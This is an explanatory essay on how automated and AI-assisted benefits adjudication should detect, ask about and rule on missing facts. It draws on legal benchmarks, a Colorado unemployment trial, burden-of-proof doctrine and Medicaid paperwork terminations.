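The best argument for their view is that the cost rule can favor guessing about a person because that person's claim is small. Take the pay-cut file again and suppose a wrong ruling would cost only $500. The expected loss is now $150, which is less than the $200 cost of asking, so this worker's case is decided by a guess, while a better-paid worker with the same story would get a phone call. The rule also depends on figures that the agency supplies, and an agency with a backlog has a reason to set the cost of delay high, whereas a duty to ask would be harder to avoid.

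The best argument on the other side is that a duty to have the facts doesn't determine how strict a check for missing facts should be. Any such check will stop some complete files and let some incomplete ones through, and whoever writes its instructions decides how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid the other, even if they never put a number on it. Delay can also breach a duty. Federal law requires agencies to pay benefits when they are due, and Magesh and colleagues report that the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90 to 52 percent during the pandemic. A system that adds needless questions in such a year harms people who have done everything the agency asked.

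Much of this disagreement disappears if the duty applies to individual rulings and the cost rule applies to the system's design. An official who knows that a decisive fact is missing and that a phone call would supply it should call, no matter how many similar workers turned out to be eligible. But the agency chooses how sensitive to make the gate before any files arrive, so it can't apply that duty then and has to weigh the two errors instead.

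The confirmed layoff remains a difficult case because a further question has a small chance of mattering, so a strict duty would require the official to ask it. But the federal standard requires only facts that are "reasonably" sufficient, and it is hard to see how an official could apply that word without considering the burden of asking and what the answer might reveal.

### Why tests need complete cases

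A model that always asks for more facts gets a perfect score for deferring on a test made up only of incomplete cases, so the test cannot distinguish it from a model that detects missing facts. Complete cases serve as controls, as healthy patients do in a trial of a diagnostic test.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of models from the information company Thomson Reuters, uses 144 legal queries with missing facts from *InsufficiencyBench* and leaves out the benchmark's 58 complete queries. The score is again F2. The larger Thomson model scored 57.9, compared with 52.7 for the open model its developers built it from.

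That could mean that the training taught the model to recognize missing facts, or that the model now lists more possible gaps whatever the query contains. The score penalizes irrelevant items on these queries only mildly, and it does not test whether the model would answer a complete query directly. The report's other legal tests might reveal a model that hedged constantly, but they do not use the same questions with the facts restored.

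Adding the complete queries would require a second score, because recall, which is part of F2, is undefined when nothing is missing. A simple option is the share of complete queries that the model answers without claiming that a fact is missing. *InsufficiencyBench* could report that no model handled both complete and incomplete queries well only because it included both.

Evaluations also need to report accuracy on controls separately. In the Korean test by Jung and colleagues, 49 of the 279 questions were controls, which came with all the law needed to answer them. A model that never accepted the law as sufficient could still score 82 percent overall by getting the other 230 questions right.

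Controls are still needed when answers are graded on quality, because a refusal makes few false statements and can still score well. One sample question from Taranukhin and Shwartz asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when she actually joined the majority. A reply that declines to discuss the case without a citation passes four of their five criteria, failing only the one that penalizes it for not correcting the mistake.

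A stricter design would test each file twice, once complete and once with a decisive fact removed, and give credit only if the system ruled on the first version and deferred on the second. A system that always ruled or always deferred would score zero, and scores would not depend on p. If the Colorado scores came from such pairs, SPEC would get between 78 and 89 percent of the pairs right, GPT 5.2 with the longer prompt between 58 and 68 percent, and Tree-of-Thoughts with gap instructions between 49 and 53 percent.

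Some controls should also lack a fact that does not affect the outcome, like the clinical cases in which the known items already settled the score. A system that defers whenever a fact is missing would pass controls that have no blanks, but it would then delay the ruling for the worker with the broken machine guard because nobody recorded whether she quit.

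## Obtaining the missing facts

When a system answers "inconclusive," someone has to obtain the missing fact, or the claimant has gained only a delay. A useful answer identifies the fact, explains why the outcome depends on it, and includes a question for someone who knows it. In the pay-cut case, the answer "insufficient evidence of objection" leaves most of this to the adjudicator. A question such as "What did you tell your employer about the new rate, and when?" can be sent directly to the worker. The question about coworkers' pay has to go to the employer, who keeps the payroll.

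It may be better to tell the adjudicator why a question matters and leave that out of the letter. A claimant who reads that benefits depend on having objected can tell which answer would help, while an open question about the conversation doesn't reveal this. But a claimant who doesn't know why the question matters may answer it carelessly, or not look for the email that would prove the point. An agency could keep the question open and also ask for any messages about the new rate.

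To obtain a missing fact and rule on it, a system must notice that the fact is missing, ask a question that will obtain it, and use the reply. The Colorado test of SPEC, the checklist system, covered only the first step, since Afane and colleagues did not test what happens when adjudicators return to the system with more information. A system can be good at one of these abilities and bad at another. Afane and colleagues also cite QuestBench, which tests models on logic and math problems with a missing variable. Models that could solve the complete problems still chose the right clarifying question only 40 to 50 percent of the time.

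### What people leave out

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, first measured how much people omit when they describe a dispute. They recruited 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. Each student worked through 50 Chinese civil judgments in which legal experts had marked two decisive details. The students read the claims and facts for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. Those without legal training included 68.1 percent of the decisive details, and the law students 86.6 percent, in messages of similar length. Of the untrained students' messages, 44 percent omitted at least one decisive detail, compared with 21 percent of the law students'.

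The task partly tested memory of strangers' disputes, and people know their own disputes better. The difference between the two groups is more informative than either group's figure, because both groups had two minutes. Legal training apparently helped students pick out what to mention.

The researchers then gave the incomplete messages to three language models, without the special prompt they used later, and sorted the replies.

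| Reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that information is missing | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gives general advice for the different possible facts | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gives general advice and ignores the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicts the verdict | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

In one message, a farmer had seized a neighbor's sheep after her flock ate the farmer's crops. The police mediated, and both signed a document. Days later the neighbor took 500 bundles of cornstalks from the farmer's field, and the farmer wanted 4,500 yuan for them. It was unclear from the message whether the document gave the neighbor the cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5 replied that the farmer could "absolutely" sue for the loss.

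The figures of 4.2 to 7.3 percent slightly understate the models' performance because they exclude advice that covers each possible fact. Such advice also deals with the gap, and lawyers often give it. Counting both kinds of reply, the models handled the missing detail responsibly 32 to 41 percent of the time. An agency can't rule both ways, though, so in adjudication advice covering each possibility would help only if it led to a question.

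### Noticing, asking and using the reply

The main LexPilot test uses 432 judgments covering 36 kinds of civil dispute. Each judgment has two consultations of equal length, one complete and one without the details that decided the case. A language model drafted the consultations, and legal experts corrected them and checked that the omissions prevented a definite conclusion. Ten models then received a prompt to predict the verdict if the facts were enough or ask one question if they were not.

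Claude Opus 5 was best at judging completeness, with a macro-F1 of 0.72, the average of its F1 scores for complete and incomplete consultations. It recognized 84 percent of the incomplete consultations but only 61 percent of the complete ones, so it asked for more information in 39 percent of the cases that needed none. Nine of the ten models erred toward asking for more information. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that a premature judgment does more harm than an unnecessary question. They are probably right about a person seeking free advice, but a benefits agency with the same error rate would ask nearly two in five claimants with complete files for more information.

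To test question quality separately, the researchers made every model ask questions. Each model had two attempts and passed if at least one question addressed the disputed point and could be answered from the case facts. Opus 5 again did best, but it failed in 26 percent of cases. LegalOne-8B, a small Chinese legal model, had judged completeness better than all five of the larger open general models, but it asked worse questions than most of them. The leading models did best on disputes over liability or ownership and worst on disputes over amounts, perhaps because an amount can depend on many scattered figures.

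The last test measured whether asking questions improved a model's predictions. The model could ask a simulated client up to three questions before predicting whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The score, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement with the courts and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" counts four times as heavily as confusing either with "partly supported".

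| Basis for the prediction | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete consultation, no questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| After the model's own questions | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| After questions that missed the decisive facts | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| After questions that obtained the decisive facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Complete consultation | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

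Asking questions helped eight of the ten models, but across all ten, scores after questioning were still on average 23.84 percent lower, in relative terms, than with the complete consultation. Opus 5, for example, scored 0.518 after questioning and 0.646 with the complete consultation. The missing details had lowered its score by 0.215 points, and its questions recovered 0.087 of those points, or about 40 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 26 percent of its loss and Gemini 30 percent.

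Poor questions explain only part of the shortfall. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed each model the missing facts and had it write questions that would obtain them. The same model then predicted the verdict from the resulting dialogue alone. Although the dialogue contained every decisive fact, the models recovered only a little over half of the loss. They may be worse at using facts that appear late in a conversation, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the dialogues also present information differently from the complete consultations.

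All three models performed worse when their questions missed the decisive facts than when they asked nothing. The experiment told the models which facts to avoid, so it doesn't show how often they would miss decisive facts on their own. But in MediQ, a simulation of clinical interviews that Afane and colleagues cite, prompting models to ask questions also lowered their performance, by 11 percent compared with an immediate diagnosis. One possible reason is that a longer conversation seems more complete even when it has added nothing useful.

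Real people also correct themselves. In another version, the simulated client first gave an incomplete or mistaken answer, then corrected it on the next turn, if there was one. Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.450, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.479 to 0.435. Zhang and colleagues describe the declines as limited, which is fair relative to the whole score, but they are large relative to the benefit of asking. A single corrected answer removed 78 percent of that benefit for Opus 5 and 86 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A system for claimants should therefore repeat its whole check after each reply, not just add the reply to its notes.

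### Questions the client never hears

A model can obtain many of the facts without asking for them, because clients volunteer a good deal. *DLawBench*, the test of legal consultations that separates the client's beliefs from the court record, scores the facts a model covers separately from the questions it asks. The model interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns and writes a legal memo. GPT-5.5 covered 84 percent of the relevant facts but earned only 58 percent of the credit for questions that legal experts considered necessary. For GLM-5.1 the figures were 77 and 36 percent. Some of this gap is harmless, since a differently worded question can obtain the same fact. But many of the experts' questions were meant to check the client's story, and a model that skips them has to rely on what the client says.

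In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 asked many relevant questions and covered 95 percent of the facts, but scored zero on the legal issues. Its thorough questioning did not help because it followed the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first establishing whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. If the questions had come from a list of legal requirements, the contract would have been near the top.

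Another client gave short, evasive answers about an online report and the photo in it. Kimi-K2.6 could not establish where the report came from or whether anyone could identify the person in the photo, but its memo treated the report as fabricated and the person as identifiable. A system that checks for missing facts only once, before it asks any questions, would not catch this presumptuousness after fact-finding. When a reply is evasive, the system should keep the requirement marked unknown.

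### When the facts are in a record

Models do much better when the rule is explicit and the source of information is cooperative. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on fictional hospital incidents that a language model had written based on de-identified Japanese incident reports. The models applied Minnesota's rules, which require hospitals to notify the state of 29 kinds of adverse event. Given the policy and a description of an incident, a model could give a verdict or request facts from an automated stand-in for the patient's record. In 1,362 of the 5,074 cases, the researchers had withheld decisive facts so that the remaining ones fitted both a reportable and a non-reportable event. Two patient-safety experts reviewed 30 of these cases and agreed that 29 were undecidable as written.

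| Model | Never asked, when facts were missing | Score for asking about the right fact | Correct verdict, facts missing at first | Correct verdict, complete cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 77.4 | 92.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 77.3 | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1% | 71.6 | 67.9% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7% | 24.6 | 43.8% | 57.5% |

Llama asked questions in most of the incomplete cases, but usually about the wrong thing. GPT-OSS-120B seldom asked, though its questions were well aimed when it did. Three models with specialist medical training hardly ever asked, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, gave a verdict without asking a question in 98.8 percent of the incomplete cases. Han and colleagues suspect that medical training rewards confident answers in one turn.

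The verdict scores also include many lucky guesses. GPT-OSS-120B asked a question in only 22.9 percent of the incomplete cases but reached the right verdict in 67.9 percent, so it must have been right without asking in at least 45 percent of them.

When Gemini could ask questions, its accuracy came within about six points of its accuracy on complete cases, a much smaller shortfall than in LexPilot. The comparison is loose because the tests use different models and scores, but Gemini may have had an easier task because its answers came from a patient record rather than a client who could forget, change their story or misunderstand the question. An unemployment claim resembles both tests, since it involves a written rule like Minnesota's and a human informant like LexPilot's client.

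### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues tested AI-drafted questions with the adjudicators who would send them. Their tool, built with Colorado's labor department, uses two small language models trained on past claims. The first suggests topics for follow-up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift." The adjudicator chooses among these or adds others, and the second model then drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit.

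Eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Each claim went to four of them, two working with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Six senior and quality-assurance staff then compared drafts for the same claim in pairs, without knowing which came from a person, the tool or both.

All eight adjudicators rated the tool at least somewhat useful. But it saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers showed no significant preference for the assisted drafts. It slightly sped up quick claims, but on harder ones the time spent editing cancelled out the time saved.

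The tool looked better against the questions that the agency had sent when the claims were live. Reviewers preferred drafts by the model alone in 54 percent of those comparisons and the historical questions in 31 percent, with the rest tied. But there were only 90 comparisons, and the result was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.1). The historical questions were also a weak baseline. Reviewers preferred questions written by adjudicators working without AI in the trial to the historical ones by 56 percent to 26. Those adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or more careful because researchers were watching, and they had no backlog to clear. An agency that compared the model only with its own past work could credit AI with an improvement that its staff might achieve with more time.

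Two adjudicators reported that the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average with the tool, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts. Reviewers had ranked their unassisted work below their colleagues'. These results fit the researchers' suggestion that the tool could help new staff most, but they come from two people whom the researchers grouped by a survey answer.

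Because the claims were old, nobody sent the new questions to a claimant or employer. The trial shows which questions experienced reviewers preferred, but not whether those questions would bring in the missing facts or lead to better rulings. Magesh and colleagues list the number of rounds of questions, the time to a decision and the appeal rate as things to measure next.

### What the 87 percent covers

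In both arms of the trial, adjudicators chose to ask for more facts in 87 percent of claims. Afane and colleagues attribute this figure to "real adjudicators" when they argue that SPEC's lead would grow in practice, but the evidence behind it is much narrower than that phrase suggests.

The 200 claims came from a pool of 94,279 that began as resignations, which tend to need more questions than undisputed layoffs. The researchers also stratified the sample, partly by whether the original adjudicator had sent follow-up questions, so its mix of claims may not match that of all resignations. The adjudicators worked in a separate test environment, where no real claimant was waiting for money.

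The share of incomplete files across an agency's whole caseload is probably lower, though the trial can't show by how much. If half of all claims were undisputed layoffs that needed no questions, and the other half resembled the sample, the share would be about 44 percent. That is below the 56 percent in the Colorado test set, so SPEC's lead over the models with the short prompt would shrink.

### The burden of answering

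Magesh and colleagues worried that a tool that drafts questions instantly would make it too easy to send them. The share of claims with a follow-up did not rise, but the average questionnaire grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3. Over 1,000 similar claims, that comes to roughly 435 extra questions. An extra half question per claim is a small burden for most people, but according to research the study cites, paperwork creates unequal access to public programs. The people who find an extra question hardest to answer may also have the most to lose from missing a deadline, and in Michigan a failure to respond was treated as fraud.

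One way to limit the burden is to penalize useless questions when training or testing a system. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal work, gives points for questions about important facts, such as the number of children in a family dispute. It deducts a point for a question like "Are you male or female?" when the answer is irrelevant to the case.

The application form can also help collect the required facts. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a form for reporting flaws in AI systems that has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. The form shows only questions that are relevant given earlier answers, and it reuses information already entered. On a benefits form designed this way, a worker who reported a layoff would not see the questions about resigning. Magesh and colleagues suggest checking for missing information while the claimant is still filling in the application, which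 could avoid a follow-up letter weeks later.

A stricter approach is to cap the number of questions. *Optimal Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Clinical Field Recovery* (2026) treats a psychiatric intake interview this way, giving the system a fixed number of turns and a bank of clinician-vetted questions to choose from. Under a cap, the order of questions matters. Suppose a benefit has two open requirements, one with a 10 percent chance of failing and the other with a 50 percent chance, and a single failure ends the case. Asking about the likelier failure first takes 1.5 questions on average, compared with 1.9 in the reverse order. The drawback is that the system then starts every inquiry by looking for a reason to deny the benefit.

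LexPilot asks one question per turn for at most three rounds, to avoid badgering the client. That suits a chat, where a reply takes seconds. If each reply by post took a week, three questions sent separately would take three weeks, while one letter containing all three would take one. A file that lacks four facts might also remain incomplete after three single questions. It makes more sense for an agency to limit the number of letters and irrelevant questions than to ask only one question at a time.

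People should also be able to end the questioning. The medical consultation agent in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) cuts off repeated rounds of questions and stops when the user asks. In LexPilot, a model that has used its three rounds must predict a verdict from the facts it has, which is reasonable in a benchmark that needs an answer to score. An agency that copied this rule would have to guess when required facts were still missing. When the questions run out, the agency should instead send the file to an adjudicator with a list of what is still unknown, whom it asked, and what they replied.

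## When the missing fact cannot be found

An adjudicator who receives a list of unknown facts may have nobody left to ask. In a dispute over a pay cut, for example, the manager who made the cut may have moved abroad, the company may have closed, and the worker may remember objecting but have no record of it. Further questions won't resolve such a case, so a sufficiency gate that can only rule or defer would return "inconclusive" indefinitely.

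The main objection to withholding a ruling when facts are missing is that it favors one side by leaving things as they are. A worker applying for benefits has no money coming in, so a permanent "inconclusive" result works as a denial. If the agency is trying to recover an overpayment, the same result lets the recipient keep the money.

Leaving a claim undecided can be worse for applicants than denying it, because they have a right to appeal a denial. *Quality Control in the Federal-State Unemployment Insurance System*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, quotes the statute that guarantees a fair hearing to everyone whose claim is "denied." Read literally, that guarantee does not cover a worker whose claim stays open.

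### The duty to decide

Legislators faced the same problem with judges long before legal software existed. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, reproduced from the official 1804 edition in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), a judge who refuses to judge on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can face prosecution for denial of justice. The penalty today is a €7,500 fine and a ban from public office for five to twenty years, according to *Les institutions judiciaires*, a French textbook on the courts. The offense also covers administrative authorities, but only if the offender persists after a warning or an order from a superior.

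Article 4 concerns gaps in the law, not in the facts. It therefore bears most directly on the proposal by Nanda and colleagues that legal AI should report when the law leaves a question open. A French court could use such a report but would still have to rule. When facts are missing, the duty to rule comes from the general structure of modern procedure, in which a judge must allow or reject a claim even if the facts are unclear.

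The duty to decide falls on the court or agency, not on every tool it uses. A program can return "inconclusive", just as a clerk can return an incomplete file, provided that someone eventually decides the case. The objection therefore holds only against a program that withholds a ruling when there is no procedure for deciding the case afterwards.

### The judge who swore that he did not know

In Roman private lawsuits, the judge was often an ordinary citizen, who could avoid giving a verdict by swearing that the matter was not clear to him (*non liquet*). The writer Aulus Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation), describes doing this himself as a young man, around the year 150.

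A man of spotless reputation claimed, without documents or witnesses, that he had lent money to a notorious liar. The defendant and his many advocates demanded a receipt, an account book or a sealed deed, and argued that the two men's characters were irrelevant. Gellius consulted friends with long experience in the courts, who thought the defendant should clearly win because the claimant had not proved the loan. Gellius could not bring himself to rule that way and went to the philosopher Favorinus.

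Favorinus cited a rule from the statesman Cato. If neither documents nor witnesses could settle a dispute, the judge should ask which party was the better man, and if they were equal, he should believe the one being sued. Since the lender was plainly the better man, Favorinus advised ruling for him. Gellius thought it presumptuous, at his age, to condemn a man on character instead of evidence. But he could not acquit the man either, so he took the oath.

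Jerue (2020), in *Gellius' Dilemma at Noctes Atticae XIV 2*, argues that Gellius knew what the law required but hesitated because his moral sympathies were with the lender. Legal historians often cite the story instead as an example of a judge who could not rule because facts were missing. The friends' advice supports Jerue's reading, since it already dealt with the missing evidence by requiring the lender to prove the loan. By taking the oath, Gellius avoided an unpleasant ruling, but unless another judge took up the case, the lender remained unpaid, just as if he had lost.

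Jerue calls Favorinus's reasoning frightening because it would let a person of good standing win against a disreputable one without any evidence. It also resembles the way language models fill gaps, since both infer the missing fact from what people of a certain kind usually do.

### How the law decides without the fact

Modern law allows an official to decide a case without claiming to know what happened. The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact stays unproved, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil disputes, a fact must be more likely true than not. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and US law often applies an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence," to civil accusations of fraud.

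A simple model shows why the standards differ. Let p be the probability that a fact is true, a the harm from wrongly treating it as true, and b the harm from wrongly treating it as false. Treating it as true causes an expected harm of (1 − p)a, and treating it as false causes pb. The first is smaller when

p > a / (a + b)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.8 if a false finding of fraud does four times as much harm as a missed fraud.

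In the same model, let s be the standard of proof. A party who must prove a fact wins only if p is above s, while an opponent who must disprove it wins only if p is below 1 − s. Moving the burden therefore changes the result whenever p is between 1 − s and s, inclusive. With a standard of 0.5, that happens only when p is exactly 0.5, but with a standard of 0.8 it happens whenever p is from 0.2 to 0.8.

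Officials rarely have such a number, and a number alone may not be enough. In the invented agency, 70 of every 100 similar workers turn out to be eligible. That is more than half, but courts are generally reluctant to accept a bare statistic as proof about one person, and legal philosophers still disagree about why. One practical reason is that the statistic would be the same for the 30 ineligible workers. An agency should not treat a model's "probably eligible" as evidence that meets the burden of proof.

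Two other devices can settle a fact before the burden of proof applies. A presumption requires the official to accept one fact once someone has proved another, unless evidence rebuts it. One example is the British rule that treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a qualifying parent. An adverse inference lets the official conclude that evidence a party withheld would have hurt that party. If the employer in the pay-cut case has the payroll and refuses to reveal who else took a cut, the adjudicator may reasonably infer that nobody else did.

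An adverse inference is fair only if the party had the evidence, knew about the request and had no good excuse for not providing it. Someone who never saw a questionnaire has not withheld evidence, which is one reason Michigan's MiDAS system was wrong to infer fraud from a failure to respond.

### One conversation, two outcomes

The Vermont Department of Labor's *Burden of Proof Information* lists who must prove what in unemployment cases. An employer who fires someone must show misconduct, and a worker who quits must show good cause attributable to the employer.

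Suppose a shop worker asked her manager for the first week of May off. She insists that he agreed, and he insists that he refused. They were alone, neither wrote anything down, and the adjudicator finds them equally believable. Assume also that taking the week without permission would be misconduct and that breaking a promise of leave would be good cause to quit.

| | She took the week off, and the employer fired her | The manager scheduled her to work that week, and she quit |
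|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Did he agree? | Did he agree? |
| What someone must prove | That he did not, so her absence was misconduct | That he did, so she had good cause |
| Who must prove it | The employer | The worker |
| Result if nobody can | Benefits | No benefits |

The evidence about the conversation is the same in both versions, so a system that found "he agreed" in the first and "he refused" in the second would contradict itself. It can avoid this by reporting "unproved" in both and then applying Vermont's burdens of proof. Neither result implies that either party is lying.

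It may also be unclear whether she quit or the employer fired her. In Massachusetts, the *Adjudication Handbook*'s chapter *Separations* (2020) places the burden of proof on the employer if the parties disagree about this. The chapter *Voluntary leaving* (2020) requires a worker who quit to show good cause, or reasons so urgent that the departure was effectively involuntary. In a state that combined Massachusetts's rule on disputed separations with Vermont's rule on misconduct, the employer would fail to prove that she quit, the agency would treat the case as a dismissal, and the employer would then fail to prove misconduct. She would get benefits, but she would lose if she had to prove that she was fired.

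A legal AI system could therefore mark every fact correctly and still reach the wrong result because its document collection lacked the rule on the burden of proof. The checklist of legal requirements should include this rule, although it is not itself a condition for benefits.

### When an agency may stop asking

Agency rules generally require an honest attempt to find the facts before the burden applies. Under the federal unemployment standard, if another source's account differs in an essential way from the claimant's, the agency must tell the claimant and allow a reply. SPEC, the checklist system, does not include this step, so an agency using it would have to add it. An agency that wants a particular document must give the worker a reasonable chance to obtain it. If the first accounts agree and give enough information for a fair decision, the agency need not investigate further.

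The standard does not cover what to do when a fact cannot be found. A U.S. Department of Labor handbook implies that the adjudicator can still decide the case after a reasonable attempt to find it. The handbook describes a process in which the adjudicator gathers the necessary facts, or makes a reasonable attempt to, and then reaches an objective determination.

Under the Social Security Administration's rule for federal disability benefits, *How we consider evidence*, evidence is insufficient when it "does not contain all the information we need" to decide. The agency can then contact the claimant's doctor again, request existing records, arrange a medical examination at its own expense, or ask the claimant or others for more information. It does not have to try all of these, and it can skip a doctor who, in its experience, will not provide the evidence. If the evidence is still insufficient,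 the agency decides "based on the evidence we have."

The rule describes a sufficiency gate until its last clause, which allows a decision without the missing fact but does not specify who loses. Under the Social Security Administration's staff manual, the examiner returns to the usual five-step evaluation. The claimant generally has to prove the earlier steps, including being unable to do past work. At the fifth step, the agency has to show that other work exists that the claimant could do. A gap in the evidence about past jobs therefore tends to hurt the claimant, while a gap about other available jobs tends to hurt the agency.

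German law states the duty to investigate more broadly. Section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to establish the facts on its own initiative and to consider all relevant facts, including those that favor the person concerned. Since 2017, it has also required an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts that the person has supplied but the automated procedure would miss. The Social Code imposes the same basic duty on welfare agencies.

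This duty also has a limit. Under section 66 of the Social Code's first book, an agency can withhold a benefit if the claimant's failure to cooperate makes the facts considerably harder to establish. The agency must first warn the claimant in writing and set a reasonable deadline. It withholds the benefit only until the claimant cooperates, and can then pay for the period missed. This is a useful middle course between leaving a claim open and rejecting it for good, but it works only if the claimant can supply what is missing.

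### When missing paperwork ends coverage

Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, shows how many people a default can affect. In a procedural termination, the state ends a person's coverage because it lacks a form or document, without finding that the person is ineligible. When states resumed eligibility reviews in 2023 after a pause during the pandemic, more than 25 million people lost coverage. The health policy organization KFF attributed roughly 70 percent of those losses to procedural reasons. Some of these people had other insurance or no longer qualified and ignored the state's letters, so the terminations alone don't show how many were still eligible.

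A new Medicaid work requirement will create many more files of this kind. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the federal agency that runs Medicaid, describes the requirement. Certain adults aged 19 to 64 must show either 80 hours a month of work, community service or similar activity, study at least half-time, or a monthly income of at least $580. Pregnant women, people who are medically frail, parents of children under 14 and several other groups are exempt. The requirement applies in 43 states and the District of Columbia.

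According to the National Law Review, states must search electronic records before asking people for proof. If a state still cannot verify that a person qualifies, it sends a notice and gives the person 30 days to reply. After that, it can refuse or end coverage, though the person may reapply at any time.

This procedure is respectable in form, with an inquiry, a deadline and a default that anyone can read in advance. But the default falls on people who may be least able to avoid it. For example, the rule exempts medically frail people, but the state has to find out who they are, and a serious illness can make it harder to answer letters.

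Holland & Knight (2026) reports that CMS expects about 2.3 million people to lose coverage in 2027 and roughly 3.2 million a year after that, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates about 5 million a year after 2028. The Urban Institute, a research organization, projects 4.9 to 10.1 million in 2028 alone, according to The Washington Times (2026). These totals include people who do not meet the requirement, so they overstate the number who would lose coverage only because a fact was missing. They also predate a delay that CMS announced in November 2026.

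Nebraska started its Medicaid work rules eight months early. Galewitz (2026), in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, reports that paperwork is the main reason enrollees there lose coverage. Pradhan (2026), in *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, describes Eli McCreary of Omaha, who learned from a hospital that he had lost his coverage shortly after doctors diagnosed him with kidney cancer.

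On November 13, CMS offered the other states an optional grace period for enforcing Medicaid work requirements, which ends on June 30, 2027 (Landi, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, 2026). States have until December 11, 2026 to decide whether to accept. Those that accept must still check whether people meet the requirements, but they can suspend denials and terminations for people who are otherwise eligible (KFF, *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements*, 2026).

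In the spring of 2027, two people subject to the same 80-hour requirement may each lack the pay slip to prove they met it. The one whose state accepted the delay keeps her coverage, while the other, whose state did not, can lose it.

### A fuller gate

These rules suggest how to extend a sufficiency gate so that every case ends in a decision:

1. **Test the file.** If every way of filling in the missing facts gives the same outcome, issue the determination.
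2. **Inquire.** Otherwise, search the agency's own records, then ask whoever is likely to know the missing fact.
3. **Set a deadline.** Allow enough time to obtain the evidence, and extend the deadline for a good reason.
4. **Test again.** When the replies arrive or the time runs out, recheck the whole file. Confirm that the questions reached the right people and that no other reasonable source remains.
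5. **Apply the burden.** If the outcome is still open, use any presumption that applies, then resolve each remaining gap against the party who had to prove the point.
6. **Record the reason.** State which fact remained unproved, how the agency looked for it, and that the outcome rests on the burden of proof.

The fifth step chooses one of the completions still possible. For each unknown fact u, the law supplies a default value d(u), and the system applies the rule with those values filled in. For the worker who quit over her week off, d(the manager agreed) is "no," because she had to prove the agreement. In a fraud case, d(the claimant intended to mislead) is also "no," because the agency makes the accusation and must prove it. With the fuller gate, MiDAS would therefore not have found fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered, and Robodebt would not have raised a debt that was unproved.

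These defaults are in a separate list that a lawyer can read, unlike the hidden defaults in the early logic programs. They apply only after an inquiry has failed. When a deadline passes, the search ends, but this does not prove anything about what happened.

The record matters because "she lacked good cause" and "she could not prove good cause" lead to the same payment but affect her differently. The first is a finding about her conduct that another official might later rely on. If she appeals, she can use the second to work out what evidence to look for. The federal unemployment standard requires the agency to keep a written record of the facts it considered and to give individual reasons for a disqualification. A ticked box or the bare phrase "voluntary quit" does not meet the standard.

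The notice to the shop worker could read as follows (an illustration):

> You told us you quit because your manager promised you the first week of May off and then scheduled you to work. Your manager denies promising this. We asked you both for messages or witnesses, but neither of you had any, and we could not establish which account is right. The law requires a person who quits to prove good cause, so we have denied your claim. We have not found that your account is false. A message or a witness could change this decision.

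A standard paragraph about appeal rights and deadlines would follow.

An agency that can close a file by applying the burden of proof has a financial incentive to do a poor job of asking for facts, especially if most burdens fall on claimants. It should therefore publish the share of its rulings that rest on the burden of proof. If one office decides 5 percent of its quit cases this way and another decides 30 percent, the second may be sending letters that people cannot understand. Each state must already have a quality control unit independent of the staff it checks, and that unit could investigate a sample of these rulings to see whether a phone call would have found the missing fact.

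### Who takes the last step

Once the file shows that a fact is unproved and the law assigns the burden of proof, the result follows mechanically. Software could apply the rule the same way every time and would not be swayed, as Gellius was, by which party seemed more respectable. It would also be fast. Ho and colleagues report that some state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims during the pandemic. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent.

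However, deciding when the rule applies takes judgment. Someone has to decide whether two accounts are evenly balanced, whether the agency tried hard enough, and whether a person had a good excuse for not replying. These standards are vague, and language models have a poor record of noticing what a file lacks. A model that ends the inquiry too early will issue a denial because a fact is missing, and the reason it gives will look lawful.

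US law is unclear about who should decide. Ho and colleagues find that the rules reserving determinations for civil servants conflict with others that push states to outsource their technology. They would test whether a person or an automated system poses the greater risk of wrongly depriving someone of a benefit. German welfare law is more direct, allowing an agency to issue a fully automated decision only if nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. An unresolved fact that would decide the outcome seems a clear reason to involve an official.

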